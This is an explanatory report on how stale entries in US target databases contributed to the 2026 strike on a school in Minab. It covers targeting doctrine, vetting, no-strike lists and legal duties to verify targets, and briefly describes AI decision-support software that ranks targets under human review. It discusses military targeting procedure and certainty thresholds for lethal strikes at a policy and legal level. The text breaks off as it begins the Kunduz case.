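# Outdated target databases and the duty to verify in AI-assisted military targeting

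## How does a building come to be on a military target list?

Armed forces keep databases of buildings and other sites they may attack, and a site can stay listed long after its use has changed. On 28 February 2026, in the first wave of US and Israeli strikes on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab that had once been part of a neighbouring naval base. A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible and had relied on old data that still classed the building as military, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, describes the attack as the deadliest reported strike of the war.

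A target record is the database entry that identifies a site, locates it and gives the reason for attacking it. The record is outdated, or stale, if the site has changed since someone last checked the record and judged it correct. Data currency means how recently someone gathered the evidence behind the record. People can open or approve a record years after that evidence was gathered.

Much of what outsiders know about how US forces make these records comes from *Target Development Standards*, an instruction issued in May 2016 by the Joint Staff, which serves the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. It was nearly ten years old when the war with Iran began, and the Joint Staff has since superseded it. It had replaced a 2014 instruction and absorbed two manuals from 2013 and 2014, so the rules change fairly often. Joint Publication 3-60, the US manual on targeting, describes the wider procedure.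 The deadlines and numbers below are from 2016, and current ones may differ.

### Creating the record

Suppose an enemy navy uses a walled storage compound on the edge of a port town. An analyst at the organisation responsible for that subject creates a facility record in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) manages for the whole US military. In part of MIDB, only accounts with the right producer code can create, change or delete records. Anyone else who spots a mistake there has to send the responsible organisation a data change request and wait for it to act.

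The compound gets a unique identifier made up of a "Basic Encyclopedia" number and a suffix. The analyst takes the coordinates of its centre from imagery, notes the distance to the nearest well-known town and outlines the boundary. A category code, or CATCODE, records the site's main purpose. If the compound has two quite different functions, the analyst can choose one function that covers both or split the site into two records with different suffixes. A physical description and a statement of why the site matters complete the basic entry.

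When a depot becomes a school, the category code in its record becomes outdated. The coordinates will still be accurate, and the walls may still match the description. The outline can also become incorrect if the owner fences off a corner of the compound for another use, because a single record then covers two places.

A military command or an agency can now propose the compound for development as a target, and staff open an electronic target folder on it. The folder holds the intelligence along with operational, planning and legal material. Staff add a fuller account of what the site does, its value to the enemy, its critical parts and the expected effect of an attack, with sources. They also look for obvious risks to civilians nearby and, if they see none, record that. The analyst has to pick a confidence rating by hand for each written entry. If the analyst forgets, the system defaults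 to "Truth Cannot Be Judged".

### Vetting, validation and approval

The command runs an independent quality check on the folder, and if the folder passes, the compound becomes a candidate target. Intelligence analysts then vet the target, which means they check that the information supporting it is accurate. The four standard participants are the CIA, the DIA, the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which handles imagery and maps). They examine nine elements of the folder, including the name, location, function code, description and sourcing. Each agency then votes to concur, concur with comments, not concur or abstain.

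The Joint Staff gives the agencies ten working days for a routine request and 48 hours for an expedited one. It asks commands to send about 20 candidates per session so that the agencies have time to assess them, and a command that wants to send more has to justify it.

Each agency votes only within its own discipline, using intelligence it produces itself, and abstains if it has nothing with which to check the site's function. Old records can therefore go unchallenged, because agencies may well abstain on a compound that nobody has looked at for years, even if they would have objected had they watched it closely.

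The Joint Staff also lets commanders skip vetting, though it advises against doing so and warns that skipping it may significantly increase their operational risk. It accepts that vetting every target on a list may not be realistic, but wants commands to vet the riskier ones, which are sites that have both civilian and military uses, have complicated functions, or are in cities. Practice may be stricter than the written guidance. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, a former senior intelligence official said no commander would think of skipping vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign.

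Every candidate target must go through validation, a check that it is lawful to attack and fits the commander's orders. A legal adviser makes a recommendation, and a validation authority, typically the general or admiral in charge of operations, decides. A target that passes goes onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if the authority wants limits on when or how forces may strike it. One that fails comes off the lists for that plan and in some cases moves to the no-strike list, a register of protected sites such as schools and hospitals.

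A compound on the joint target list is valid only for planning. For an operation, staff select targets from the list and nominate them for attack. A board merges and ranks the nominations, and the joint force commander or a delegate approves the result. This second round of validation makes the target valid for engagement. Staff also choose weapons and exact aimpoints and estimate the harm to civilians, usually after the compound has been added to the list.

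Much of this checking starts from the same record. According to a Just Security analysis, military lawyers take part at each level of command, but a legal review that relied on an outdated DIA classification would not have exposed the basic error at Minab. The analysis treats this as a failure of the system more than of one person. It argues that the duty to verify extends beyond the DIA to the targeting officers, the lawyers and the commander who approves the strike. The estimate of civilian harm has the same weakness, because staff who believe a building is an empty depot will predict few deaths there.

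### The targeting cycle and its rules on currency

US doctrine arranges this work in a joint targeting cycle of six phases:

1. Commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent: the commander decides what the attacks should achieve.
2. Target development and prioritization: staff build the folders, vet and validate the candidates, and rank them.
3. Capabilities analysis: planners match weapons and other means to targets.
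4. Commander's decision and force assignment: the commander settles what to attack and which units will do it.
5. Mission planning and force execution: the units plan the attack in detail and carry it out.
6. Combat assessment: analysts judge the effect and whether to strike again.

Checking that target data is current belongs mainly in phase two, where the Minab process probably failed, according to Just Security. But the Joint Staff expects staff to keep developing a target through the later phases, and if its location, structure or function changes, they may have to revise the data as late as phase five, while the mission is under way.

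The strictest rule in the 2016 standards is the intelligence cut-off date. Each command limits how old the intelligence behind its listed targets may be, and the description of each site's function must be based on information within that limit. When a target passes the limit, staff must tell the validation authority that its validity has expired, and the target comes off the list. It should be vetted and validated again before it returns. Because commands set their own limits, the protection depends on what limit each one chooses and whether anyone enforces it. The Decoder, citing the same investigation, reports that target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

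The other rules are looser. Commands should review the target lists attached to their war plans at least every three years. While a target remains within its cut-off date, they should vet it again only if someone has observed a significant change in what the site does, so a change that nobody notices does not prompt new vetting. For aimpoints, the exact spots that weapons should hit, the Joint Staff recommends a fresh evaluation every five years, which includes checking current imagery to confirm the status and function of the building or feature. But the age of the imagery from which analysts measured the aimpoint is not a deciding factor in judging its quality, as long as the positioning data remains valid. This makes sense for measuring location, since a building stays where it is, but an old picture is much weaker evidence of who is inside.

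### Three dates on one record

Much of the confusion about whether a record is current arises because it can carry several dates, and a recent date can make old evidence look new.

| Date | What happened then | Where it appears in the 2016 standards |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence gathered | A satellite, an intercept or a human source last showed what the site was | In the cited sources and image identifiers; the intelligence cut-off date sets a limit on it |
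| Record edited | An analyst last wrote or changed an entry | "Date of Last Information"; the coordinate date of an aimpoint |
| Record approved | A reviewer or a validation authority last accepted it | Quality-control and validation dates |

The Joint Staff defines the "Date of Last Information" as the date on which an analyst created or revised the remark, meaning the block of text in the record. Most readers would mistake it for the date of the newest intelligence. Aimpoint records have separate fields for the date of creation or last change, the date of the quality check and the date of the latest validation. None of those fields gives the age of the imagery, though a careful reader could trace it through the image identifiers.

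Suppose a satellite photographs the compound in 2012, an analyst rewrites a sentence of its description in 2019, and a board validates it in 2025. At the start of 2026, the newest date on file is a year old, but the evidence is about fourteen years old. Something like this seems to have happened with the school in Minab. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database, and the imagery in use was seven years old.

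### MIDB and its replacement

Sources disagree about the age of MIDB, though all three cited here describe a system that depends heavily on manual data entry. The Decoder dates it to the 1980s. Route Fifty's *DIA preps for next-gen data environment* (2019) describes a database that runs on 1990s technology, with physical servers spread over several networks. Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* puts it at more than 30 years old. Some of the difference may come from whether a source is dating the first version or a later rebuild.

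The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the planned replacement for MIDB. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) found that MIDB could no longer meet demand. It lacked the capacity to store everything that military users needed, relied on staff to update records and could not use machine learning. Hundreds of other planning, intelligence and operations systems connected to it, including the toolbox that joint forces use for targeting, so a wrong function code in MIDB can spread to other systems. The DIA planned only limited software improvements to MIDB during the changeover.

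MIDB's replacement is the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, or MARS. The DIA began work on it in 2018 and released a basic first module, for infrastructure, in May 2020, with four more to follow. MARS is meant to take in data automatically, help analysts detect anomalies and include publicly available information, which MIDB does not hold. GAO recorded policy, technical and operational risks, including that no single data model can handle signals, text and images together. It also found that the military commands and agencies that would depend on MARS were unsure how the DIA used their feedback. Its only recommendation was a comprehensive plan to involve these users, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence agreed. The audit examined how the new system was managed and did not test whether individual target records were correct.

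The transition from MIDB to MARS is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder. The programme's chief told Defense Daily that MARS would be fully operational in early 2026 and that MIDB would retire after that, so the war with Iran began at about the time the old database was due to be retired. Better software would not solve the staffing problem. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

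### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know about in advance and schedule for attack, mostly fixed sites such as the compound. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear during operations or that staff identify too late to schedule, such as a missile launcher on a road. The Joint Staff applies the same general standards to both but accepts that staff will know less about a dynamic target before they strike it, because they have less time. In a crisis, forces may attack targets that never went through vetting.

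Old records do the most damage in deliberate targeting. When the target is a launcher on a road, somebody has usually just seen it, so the evidence is fresh and the danger is haste or mistaken identification. A fixed site may sit in a war plan for years before the war starts, and commanders may then order strikes on a great many such sites within hours. If nobody checks the site again, the record is the only evidence that it is still what it was. Yet deliberate targeting also leaves the most time to check, because a building can't move.

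The two kinds overlap. The Joint Staff tells forces that strike at short notice to keep a standing list of sensitive places in the area and check it before they attack, and that list can also become outdated.

### AI decision-support systems

An AI decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends information for people who decide on attacks, but does not fire weapons itself. US forces used one against Iran, the Maven Smart System from the software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It then recommends which unit should strike a target, with what munitions and by what line of attack. In late 2024, developers connected Maven to Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic, so that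 commanders could list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. The US military has since barred Anthropic and recruited other suppliers, including OpenAI. Maven helps select and rank targets in phase two of the targeting cycle, choose weapons and units in phases three and four, and report damage in phase six. It can produce a new target list from the damage reports within minutes. Human officers are supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike.

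## What must an attacker check before a strike?

Officers who review a target list must follow the law of armed conflict as well as their own doctrine. Most of the rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and had 174 parties in 2024. The United States and Israel have not joined it, so its rules bind them only where the same rules exist in customary law, which comes from what states consistently do and accept as obligatory. Lawyers often start from a 2005 study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross, though the US government disputed parts of it.

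A planner meets the rules in roughly this order:

| Article | Duty | Red Cross study | US position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52(2) | Attack only military objectives | Rule 8 | Accepts it as custom |
| 52(3) | In doubt, presume that a normally civilian object is in civilian use | No separate rule | Has applied its own presumption since 2023 |
| 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians | Rule 15 | Lawyers disagree |
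| 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify the target | Rule 16 | Accepts a duty to take feasible precautions to verify |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend the attack if the target proves not to be military | Rule 19 | Accepts a matching duty |

### Is the building military now?

Under Article 52(2), a building must meet two tests before it can be attacked. It must contribute effectively to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use", and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". In *Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka*, Schmitt (2024) and a group of military lawyers and academics applied these terms to an imaginary war. An arms depot qualifies by nature, because it is military in character. A house where soldiers store weapons qualifies by use, and a house that they will probably take over qualifies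 by purpose. The advantage is definite if the attacker can perceive it and is not just speculating.

The list of criteria does not include past use. The walled compound in the previous section was a military objective by nature while the navy kept stores there. Once the navy has left and a school has moved in, only present or expected military use could make the compound a target again, and an old category code is not evidence of either. Just Security likewise interprets the words "ruling at the time" as requiring an assessment of what the object is when it is attacked.

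An outdated boundary line in a target record can be as serious a mistake as an outdated function code, because part of a military site may have been split off for civilian use. In Schmitt's imaginary war, an army uses a civilian airport so heavily that the whole airport could count as one military objective, but a terminal used only by civilians would keep its protection if it stood in a separate building. By the same reasoning, a school in a fenced-off corner of the compound is protected even if the navy still occupies the rest.

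### What if there is doubt?

Under Article 52(3), an attacker who doubts whether a normally civilian object, such as a place of worship, house or school, is serving a military purpose must presume that it is not. The rule depends on someone having a doubt, and an analyst may have none if the object's file is coded as naval storage and has a recent approval date.

The US Defense Department rejected this presumption in the 2015 edition of its *Law of War Manual*, its authoritative legal guidance for military personnel. It denied that the presumption existed in customary law and argued that it might demand more certainty than war allows and encourage defenders to mix military sites with civilian ones. The department reversed its position in July 2023, and commanders and other decision-makers must now presume that an object is protected unless "the information available at the time indicates"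 that it is a military objective. Kumar (2026) cited that text as current in April 2026 in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*. Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, explained in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that the manual gives the department's views and not necessarily those of the whole government.

In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), William Boothby, a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, examines the new wording. He finds that the department still avoids saying outright that Article 52(3) is customary law, although it notes that the United States accepted identical words in a treaty on landmines. Boothby thinks the article is customary law. He also reports an objection from the legal scholars Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts that the American presumption is broader than the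 treaty's. The treaty rule applies only when there is doubt, but US forces are to treat everything as protected from the outset.

A planner can overcome the presumption that a site is protected just by reading its database entry, because the entry is itself information indicating a military objective. The presumption should make planners more likely to catch an outdated record, but with or without it, they will miss such a record unless someone has a separate duty to check that it is still accurate.

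### Constant care and the duty to verify

Article 57(1) requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. The Red Cross commentary on the treaty defines operations broadly, as movements and other activities carried out with a view to combat. Maintaining a target database during a war arguably falls within that definition. That reading would be useful because a record can go out of date while nobody is planning to attack the site it describes.

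Whether the United States owes this duty is disputed. Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, writes that the United States accepts constant care as customary law. Schmitt doubts that the duty is customary, because the United States and other states outside the treaty do not seem to describe their obligations in those terms. If a customary rule exists, in his view, it would require forces to consider the danger to civilians during operations. The disagreement has little effect on a planned strike, where a more specific duty applies, but it matters more for routine maintenance of the database.

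Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), the people who plan an attack or order it must take every feasible step to confirm that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. Rule 16 of the Red Cross study places the same duty on "each party to the conflict". Under that wording, an armed force could not easily excuse itself by saying its planners trusted the database, because the people who maintain the database belong to the same party.

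In a talk published in IIHL (2021), a speaker at a round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law argued that the duty falls on whoever within a force has the authority and practical ability to take the precaution. A missile crew cannot order new satellite images, but the headquarters that put the building on the target list probably can. Some states declared on joining the treaty that certain precautions concern only commanders above a given level, but the speaker saw no basis for that in the text.

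In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal in The Hague reviewed NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, in which American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. The committee said a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about potential targets, and must direct forces to use the available technical means to identify targets properly during operations. Without these duties, an army could reduce its obligations by not gathering information, because commanders are judged on the information they had. But the committee left commanders and aircrew some discretion over which resources to use, and its report was advice to a prosecutor, with less authority than a court's judgment.

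Some states describe the duty more strictly than others. Kumar lists Australia, Côte d'Ivoire, the Netherlands and France among those that require accurate intelligence before an attack, including on where protected sites are and how civilians live around the target. The standard in the US manual is a good-faith decision based on the information available. Boothby notes in Articles of War that the manual still does not use the phrase "reasonably available", although in his view the law obliges decision-makers to consider all relevant information they could reasonably obtain. On a narrow reading, "available" covers only what is already in the target folder, while "reasonably available" would also include what a new satellite image or a web search would have shown. The manual's 2023 revision narrows this gap with a new section that requires planners to take feasible precautions to verify targets.

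The duty to take precautions continues after approval. Under Article 57(2)(b), forces must cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective. The speaker in the IIHL text describes precautions as a continuous obligation that usually lasts until the attack and sometimes continues during it. An analyst who spots a playground on a new image the night before a strike needs a quick way to reach the unit that will fire. But the duty to cancel does not by itself require anyone to look for the playground, so it does not replace verification beforehand.

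### What counts as feasible?

States generally take "feasible" to mean "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. The US Defense Department describes the duty to take precautions as one of due regard or diligence, not an absolute requirement to do everything possible. How much a commander must check therefore varies a great deal.

How much an attacker must check depends most on the time available. Soldiers under fire from a building may have seconds to decide. In the 2023 manual, the department gives troops in contact with the enemy as its example of military considerations that limit what is practicable, and adds that a planned future attack may call for more information before approval. The UK Ministry of Defence makes a similar distinction in its manual: an air or artillery commander who compiles a target list from a distance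 has more time to decide, while a tank commander with enemy vehicles in sight can verify them more easily. The commander with the list has to use the extra time to verify targets that are out of sight.

A commander with a drone overhead can keep watching the target until the moment of attack. But even a well-equipped force has to ration its aircraft and analysts, and it may have good reasons to send them elsewhere, such as the risk of losing a scarce drone or giving away a surprise attack. In 2015 the US Defense Department also listed as a consideration the cost of a precaution "in terms of time, resources, or money". Other lawyers object to counting money because almost any check costs something and a force could too easily use the expense as an excuse.

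An attacker may also legitimately consider the risk to its own forces. Flying low over a defended base to identify one building might get a crew killed. But the same definition includes humanitarian considerations, so this risk does not automatically decide whether the check is required. The risk also depends on the method. If the building can be identified by satellite, the danger of a low flight does not justify leaving it unidentified.

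The kind of target affects how difficult the check is and how much is at stake. A warship is hard to confuse with anything civilian, but a plain two-storey block beside a naval base could be a barracks, a clinic or a school. Forces should also consider past mistakes with similar targets or sources, which is a reason to check inherited database entries more carefully than fresh observations.

An attack on a building cannot lawfully go ahead unless the evidence on hand shows that the building is a military objective, even if the commander has good reasons for being unable to check it.

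### How sure must the attacker be?

The treaty does not set a required level of certainty. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, traced the negotiations of the 1970s and found that delegates never settled how much doubt should stop an attack. There is wide agreement that speculation is not enough to justify an attack, and that forces may sometimes attack despite some doubt. The British government holds that only "substantial doubt" triggers the presumption that a person is a civilian, and that this presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect troops.

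Scholars have proposed several standards for how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Adil Haque argues that the attacker must at least reasonably believe that a person is a lawful target. The evidence for that belief must clearly outweigh the evidence against it and be reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all. The required certainty rises quickly as the target's military importance falls, reaching near-certainty for a member of an armed group who does only minor administrative work. Haque sets the standard this way because he considers killing an innocent person by mistake morally worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one. He developed it for people, not buildings.

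Geoffrey Corn borrows a set of increasingly strict standards from American law on police searches. An attacker would need reasonable suspicion to strike enemy soldiers and equipment in a conventional war, probable cause to strike objects that normally serve civilian purposes, and a preponderance of the evidence to strike civilians suspected of joining the fighting. The standard for a building would therefore depend on how it is first classified. If a database still lists a school as the military depot it used to be, the attacker would need only reasonable suspicion to strike it, when the school should require probable cause.

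Schmitt and Schauss prefer a sliding scale, which they write as an inequality. An attack is justified when

value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it.

One analysis breaks the probability that a strike achieves its intended effect into three factors: the chance that the target is correctly identified, the chance that the weapon destroys it, and how far its destruction would bring about that effect. It calculates the probability of unintended harm by multiplying the chance of misidentification by the chance that the weapon destroys the building.

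The formula becomes simpler if the weapon is equally likely to destroy the building whatever it is. Call the chance of correct identification *p*, the value of the unintended harm *H*, and the military benefit *B*, already adjusted for how well the destruction serves its purpose. The chance of misidentification is then 1 − *p*, and the attack passes when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If the harm from a mistake would equal the benefit of the strike, the attacker needs to be more than 50% sure that the target is military. If the harm would be ten times the benefit, the attacker needs to be about 91% sure, and at a hundred times, about 99%. But if the benefit were nine times the harm, 10% would be enough, and the attacker could strike a building that was very probably civilian. That is hard to reconcile with a presumption of civilian use, and Haque's minimum of reasonable belief would rule it out.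 Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formulas mechanically, because nobody can measure the values precisely, and they decline to name a threshold.

The harm in the formula is the harm that would follow if the identification were wrong. A planner cannot take it from an old record, just as staff cannot reliably estimate civilian deaths from one. The planner should instead ask what else the building could plausibly be by now.

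US forces have at times set stricter standards as policy. In 2013 the Obama administration required "near certainty" about the target, and near certainty that no non-combatants would be hurt, for counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active fighting. Ground troops in Afghanistan and Iraq needed "positive identification", meaning reasonable certainty that the target was legitimate. As a matter of law, the 2023 manual sets no fixed standard of proof. Decision-makers must honestly believe that the target is a military objective and use reasonable professional judgment, taking into account their time and resources, the risks to civilians and their own forces, and the expected military advantage.

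All of these standards deal with the strength of a belief, but an outdated record can produce a strong belief that is wrong. The department treats measures against cognitive bias, such as training or a "red team" assigned to challenge the assessment, as good practice that the law does not require. Boothby's commentary in Articles of War replies that if a force knows that bias leads to mistaken targets and that such measures reduce it, they are part of the legal duty to take feasible precautions. His argument applies equally to the tendency to trust a label because it is already in the system.

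### A worked example

Suppose planners have spent six months preparing a campaign, and the compound is on their target list as a naval store. It is a fixed building, and no air defence prevents satellites or drones from observing it. The newest image in the folder is seven years old, and a board approved the target last year.

The planners first have to establish that the compound is a military objective now. They have good evidence only of what it was seven years ago. Nothing in the folder raises a doubt, so Article 52(3), which applies in cases of doubt, does not obviously help. But a careful planner would treat seven-year-old evidence about a site next to a town as a reason for doubt in itself.

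Attackers then have to do what is feasible to verify the target. The usual reasons for not checking do not apply, because the attackers have months, the building will stay where it is, and looking at it puts nobody in danger. They can order a new image, compare it with the old one, check public maps and search for the address online. The comparison has to cover how people use the site as well as whether the walls are still standing, so a new street gate, a dividing wall or sports pitch markings would all be relevant. If the results suggest that the building is a school but do not settle the question, there is doubt, and the presumption of civilian use applies.

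Just Security similarly argues about Minab that feasibility requires target data to be at least "reasonably current" for a fixed site that the attacker is free to observe. Kumar argues that any reasonable commander would have satellite images updated regularly. The treaty does not contain these requirements, so both are interpretations of "feasible", but on facts like these it is hard to see how any interpretation would excuse going seven years without looking at the site.

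The planners' best defense is that they may have a thousand buildings to check, even if checking one is easy. If each check takes an analyst 20 minutes, a thousand checks would take about 333 hours, or a little over eight working weeks for one person, which is manageable in six months. The defense is stronger if there are far more targets or far less time. Even then, the planners can check the riskiest sites first and leave unverified ones out of the opening strikes, because the commander usually decides how long the target list is. A later section discusses whether a fast campaign or the use of AI changes the duty.

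The planners might also argue that they relied on the intelligence agency. The US manual lets people rely on information from others, and nobody expects every officer to repeat the agency's work. But the planners could see the date of the image, so their reliance is harder to defend than that of the crew, who received only coordinates.

The answer would depend on the facts. If soldiers were taking rocket fire from the compound, the fire would be current evidence of military use, and the age of the image would hardly matter for that question. The soldiers would still have to consider who else might be inside. If cloud and air defences had blocked observation for weeks, the planners might have done all they could with older images and a recent human source, but with neither they would be guessing.

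### Why is there no age limit?

Neither Article 52 nor Article 57 sets a maximum age for target information, probably because no single limit would suit every target. An image of a mobile missile launcher may be useless after an hour, while an image of a runway may be good for years. A limit short enough for the launcher would be impossible to meet across a whole target list, and one suited to the runway would be too lax for a building in a growing town. The delegates of the 1970s similarly chose flexible words such as "feasible" because the rules had to cover forces with very different means. A fixed limit could also protect careless attackers. If the limit were one year, a commander with an eleven-month-old image could ignore a newer one and still claim to have complied.

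The law sets no maximum age for target information, so old information does not by itself make an attack unlawful. A reviewer has to ask how likely the site was to have changed, how much harm a mistake would do, and how hard it would have been to get newer information. Newer satellite images of an ordinary building are usually easy to get, so relying on old ones becomes hard to defend quite soon.

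Any firm limit on the age of target intelligence has to come from an armed force's own rules, such as the intelligence cut-off dates that US commands set for their target lists. Missing such a deadline does not automatically breach the law of armed conflict, but the deadline suggests that the force thought a fresh check was practicable. Meeting the deadline is not a complete defence if newer evidence was easy to get.

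This flexibility makes compliance harder to judge afterwards. The law rules out hindsight, so a reviewer has to reconstruct what the planners knew and could have found out at the time. Nasu, in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, describes a widening gap between commanders, who use the law to guide upcoming decisions, and outside reviewers, who apply it to the results. A dated note of which images an analyst examined and what the analyst concluded about the building's use would give both groups a record to consult. Personal liability for failing to check is a separate question with a higher legal threshold.

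## How do no-strike lists work, and how do they fail?

US planners also compare each target with the no-strike list of protected sites. The rules come from a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which also covers estimating harm to civilians. Earlier editions came out in 2009 and 2012, so the Joint Staff has probably issued a newer one since 2015, but it restricts the instruction's release. The details below are from the December 2015 edition.

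### What goes on the list

The Joint Chiefs sort protected sites into two categories. Category I, the more sensitive, covers embassies, places of worship, museums, hospitals, schools, refugee camps, prisons, dams, plants that could release toxic chemicals, and the property of bodies such as the United Nations and the Red Cross. It also includes buildings that support astronauts. Category II covers homes, hotels, stadiums, markets, banks, police stations, food stores and most public utilities.

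To start a no-strike list for a country, staff search MIDB for a core set of category codes, such as 49610 for primary and secondary schools and 43410 for hospitals. The no-strike list therefore depends on the same field as the target list. If a school occupies a building that MIDB still codes as naval storage, the search misses the school, and the outdated code causes an error in both lists.

People then add sites by hand. Military units, intelligence agencies, the State Department, allies and aid organisations can all supply information, and the Joint Chiefs tell commands to expect some of it by fax, phone, e-mail or in person. One DIA division maintains the data on schools, religious sites and embassies, and the agency's National Center for Medical Intelligence does the same for hospitals. Each nomination goes to the organisation responsible for that kind of record, which checks the category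 code. The regional commander approves the list and should appoint one coordinator to run it.

A good nomination gives the site's name, its coordinates and their source, the outline of its perimeter and, if known, how many people work there and when. The Joint Chiefs want protected sites located as accurately as targets, but a command may add an unverified site that is at risk and confirm the details later. That seems sensible, since leaving a site off the list can lead to deaths, which is worse than the delay a wrong entry usually causes the commander.

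When a target list exists, analysts are supposed to use it to decide where to search for protected sites. Otherwise they start with the national capital and work down through regional capitals and other cities by size. Under these rules, analysts should look for schools and clinics in and around every naval base on the target list, even if the base is in a small town. A protected site on a base needs its own record, with its own outline and category code, and staff must assume that it serves a protected purpose unless they confirm otherwise.

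### How a site loses its protection

When a school becomes a lawful target because an army stores weapons there, staff keep the original record and add a second one with a "hostile" category code. The command then takes the school off the no-strike list, records the time and the reason, and puts it on the target list or the restricted list. Normally, only the regional commander or a delegate can make this change. Forces can skip the procedure when troops are taking fire from the site, or when intelligence confirms its military use and the strike can't wait. Hospitals have extra protection under the Geneva Conventions, which require an attacker to first give a warning and, where appropriate, a reasonable time to comply.

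The procedure for restoring protection is weaker. The Joint Chiefs recommend periodic reviews, but if a school shows no sign of returning to its original use after 12 months, commands should arrange to delete the protected record and leave only the military one. Analysts are supposed to keep reviewing the deleted entry. If they don't, and the soldiers leave in the fourteenth month, the pupils return to a building listed in the database only as a military target.

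### Restricted targets and unlisted sites

The restricted target list, by contrast, contains valid military targets with limits on how they can be struck. These limits may rule out a particular type of weapon or require a named official's approval. The reasons can be political or environmental, or the target may be more useful as a source of intelligence than destroying it would be. The Joint Chiefs require commands to keep this list separate from the no-strike list.

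A site that appears on neither list is not automatically open to attack, because the law requires evidence that it is a military objective, and absence from a register of protected places is not such evidence. The register is also incomplete by design. Its core codes leave out homes, hotels and markets, which the law protects just as it protects schools. The Joint Chiefs describe the core set as "not all inclusive", and they make every commander, analyst and weapons operator responsible for identifying targets and looking for protected sites nearby. If planners treated an empty search result as clearance, they could attack a protected site that was left off the register by mistake.

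### The estimate of civilian harm

Planners use the same information about protected sites to estimate collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to civilians and their property. The method has five basic questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there protected sites or civilians within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method of attack reduce the harm?
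4. How many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Is the harm excessive compared with the military advantage, and does the decision need to go to a higher commander?

In 2015 the Joint Chiefs reworded the question about identification to make clear that identifying the target is not mainly the responsibility of the analyst who prepares the estimate. That analyst assesses the danger to the target's neighbours and relies largely on others to identify the target.

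A limit on the age of images could still expose an outdated record. Before a strike, the images used for the collateral damage estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if the force commander agrees and intelligence shows no sign of change in the area. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) already had these limits. They are meant to catch changes around the target, but images of the surroundings will usually show the target too. The seven-year-old imagery that The Decoder described at Minab would have far exceeded both limits.

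However, the Joint Chiefs note that the rule does not set a schedule for updating databases, so an entry can have a new picture but an old category code. An analyst counting the houses around a supposed depot may also not check whether the building is still used as one.

### Missing, misplaced and duplicate entries

The simplest failure is that nobody adds a protected site to the list, and new sites are most at risk. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the attack on Minab also hit a public health clinic. Satellite images show that a wall had separated the clinic from the naval base since around 2024. The clinic's opening in 2025 was public. Local media reported it, and the commander-in-chief of Iran's Revolutionary Guards cut the ribbon. The article does not establish whether the clinic was on the no-strike list,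 but a list last updated two years before the attack would have missed it.

An entry can also protect the wrong building. In 1999, US databases still listed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade at its former address, so a search around the new embassy would have found nothing to avoid. The Joint Chiefs tell the DIA to look for related mistakes, including inaccurate city-centre coordinates and wrong category codes.

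Sometimes one site has two entries, a protected one under its current name and a military one under an older name. The DIA is also supposed to look for sites with several names or identification numbers, and commands must compare the target and no-strike lists whenever either changes. But comparing names would not match the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab with a building on a naval base. Staff or automated software would have to compare locations.

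The Minab school may have been a case of this. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Central Command officers created the strike coordinates from outdated DIA data. This is evidence of an old military entry but not of a second, protected one. Without a protected entry, comparing the two lists would have found no conflict.

### Kunduz, 2015

A no-strike list can also fail when the entry is correct but the people who fire never see it. On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130U gunship destroyed the main building of a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) trauma hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. The hospital had been on Central Command's no-strike list since 28 October 2014, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016).

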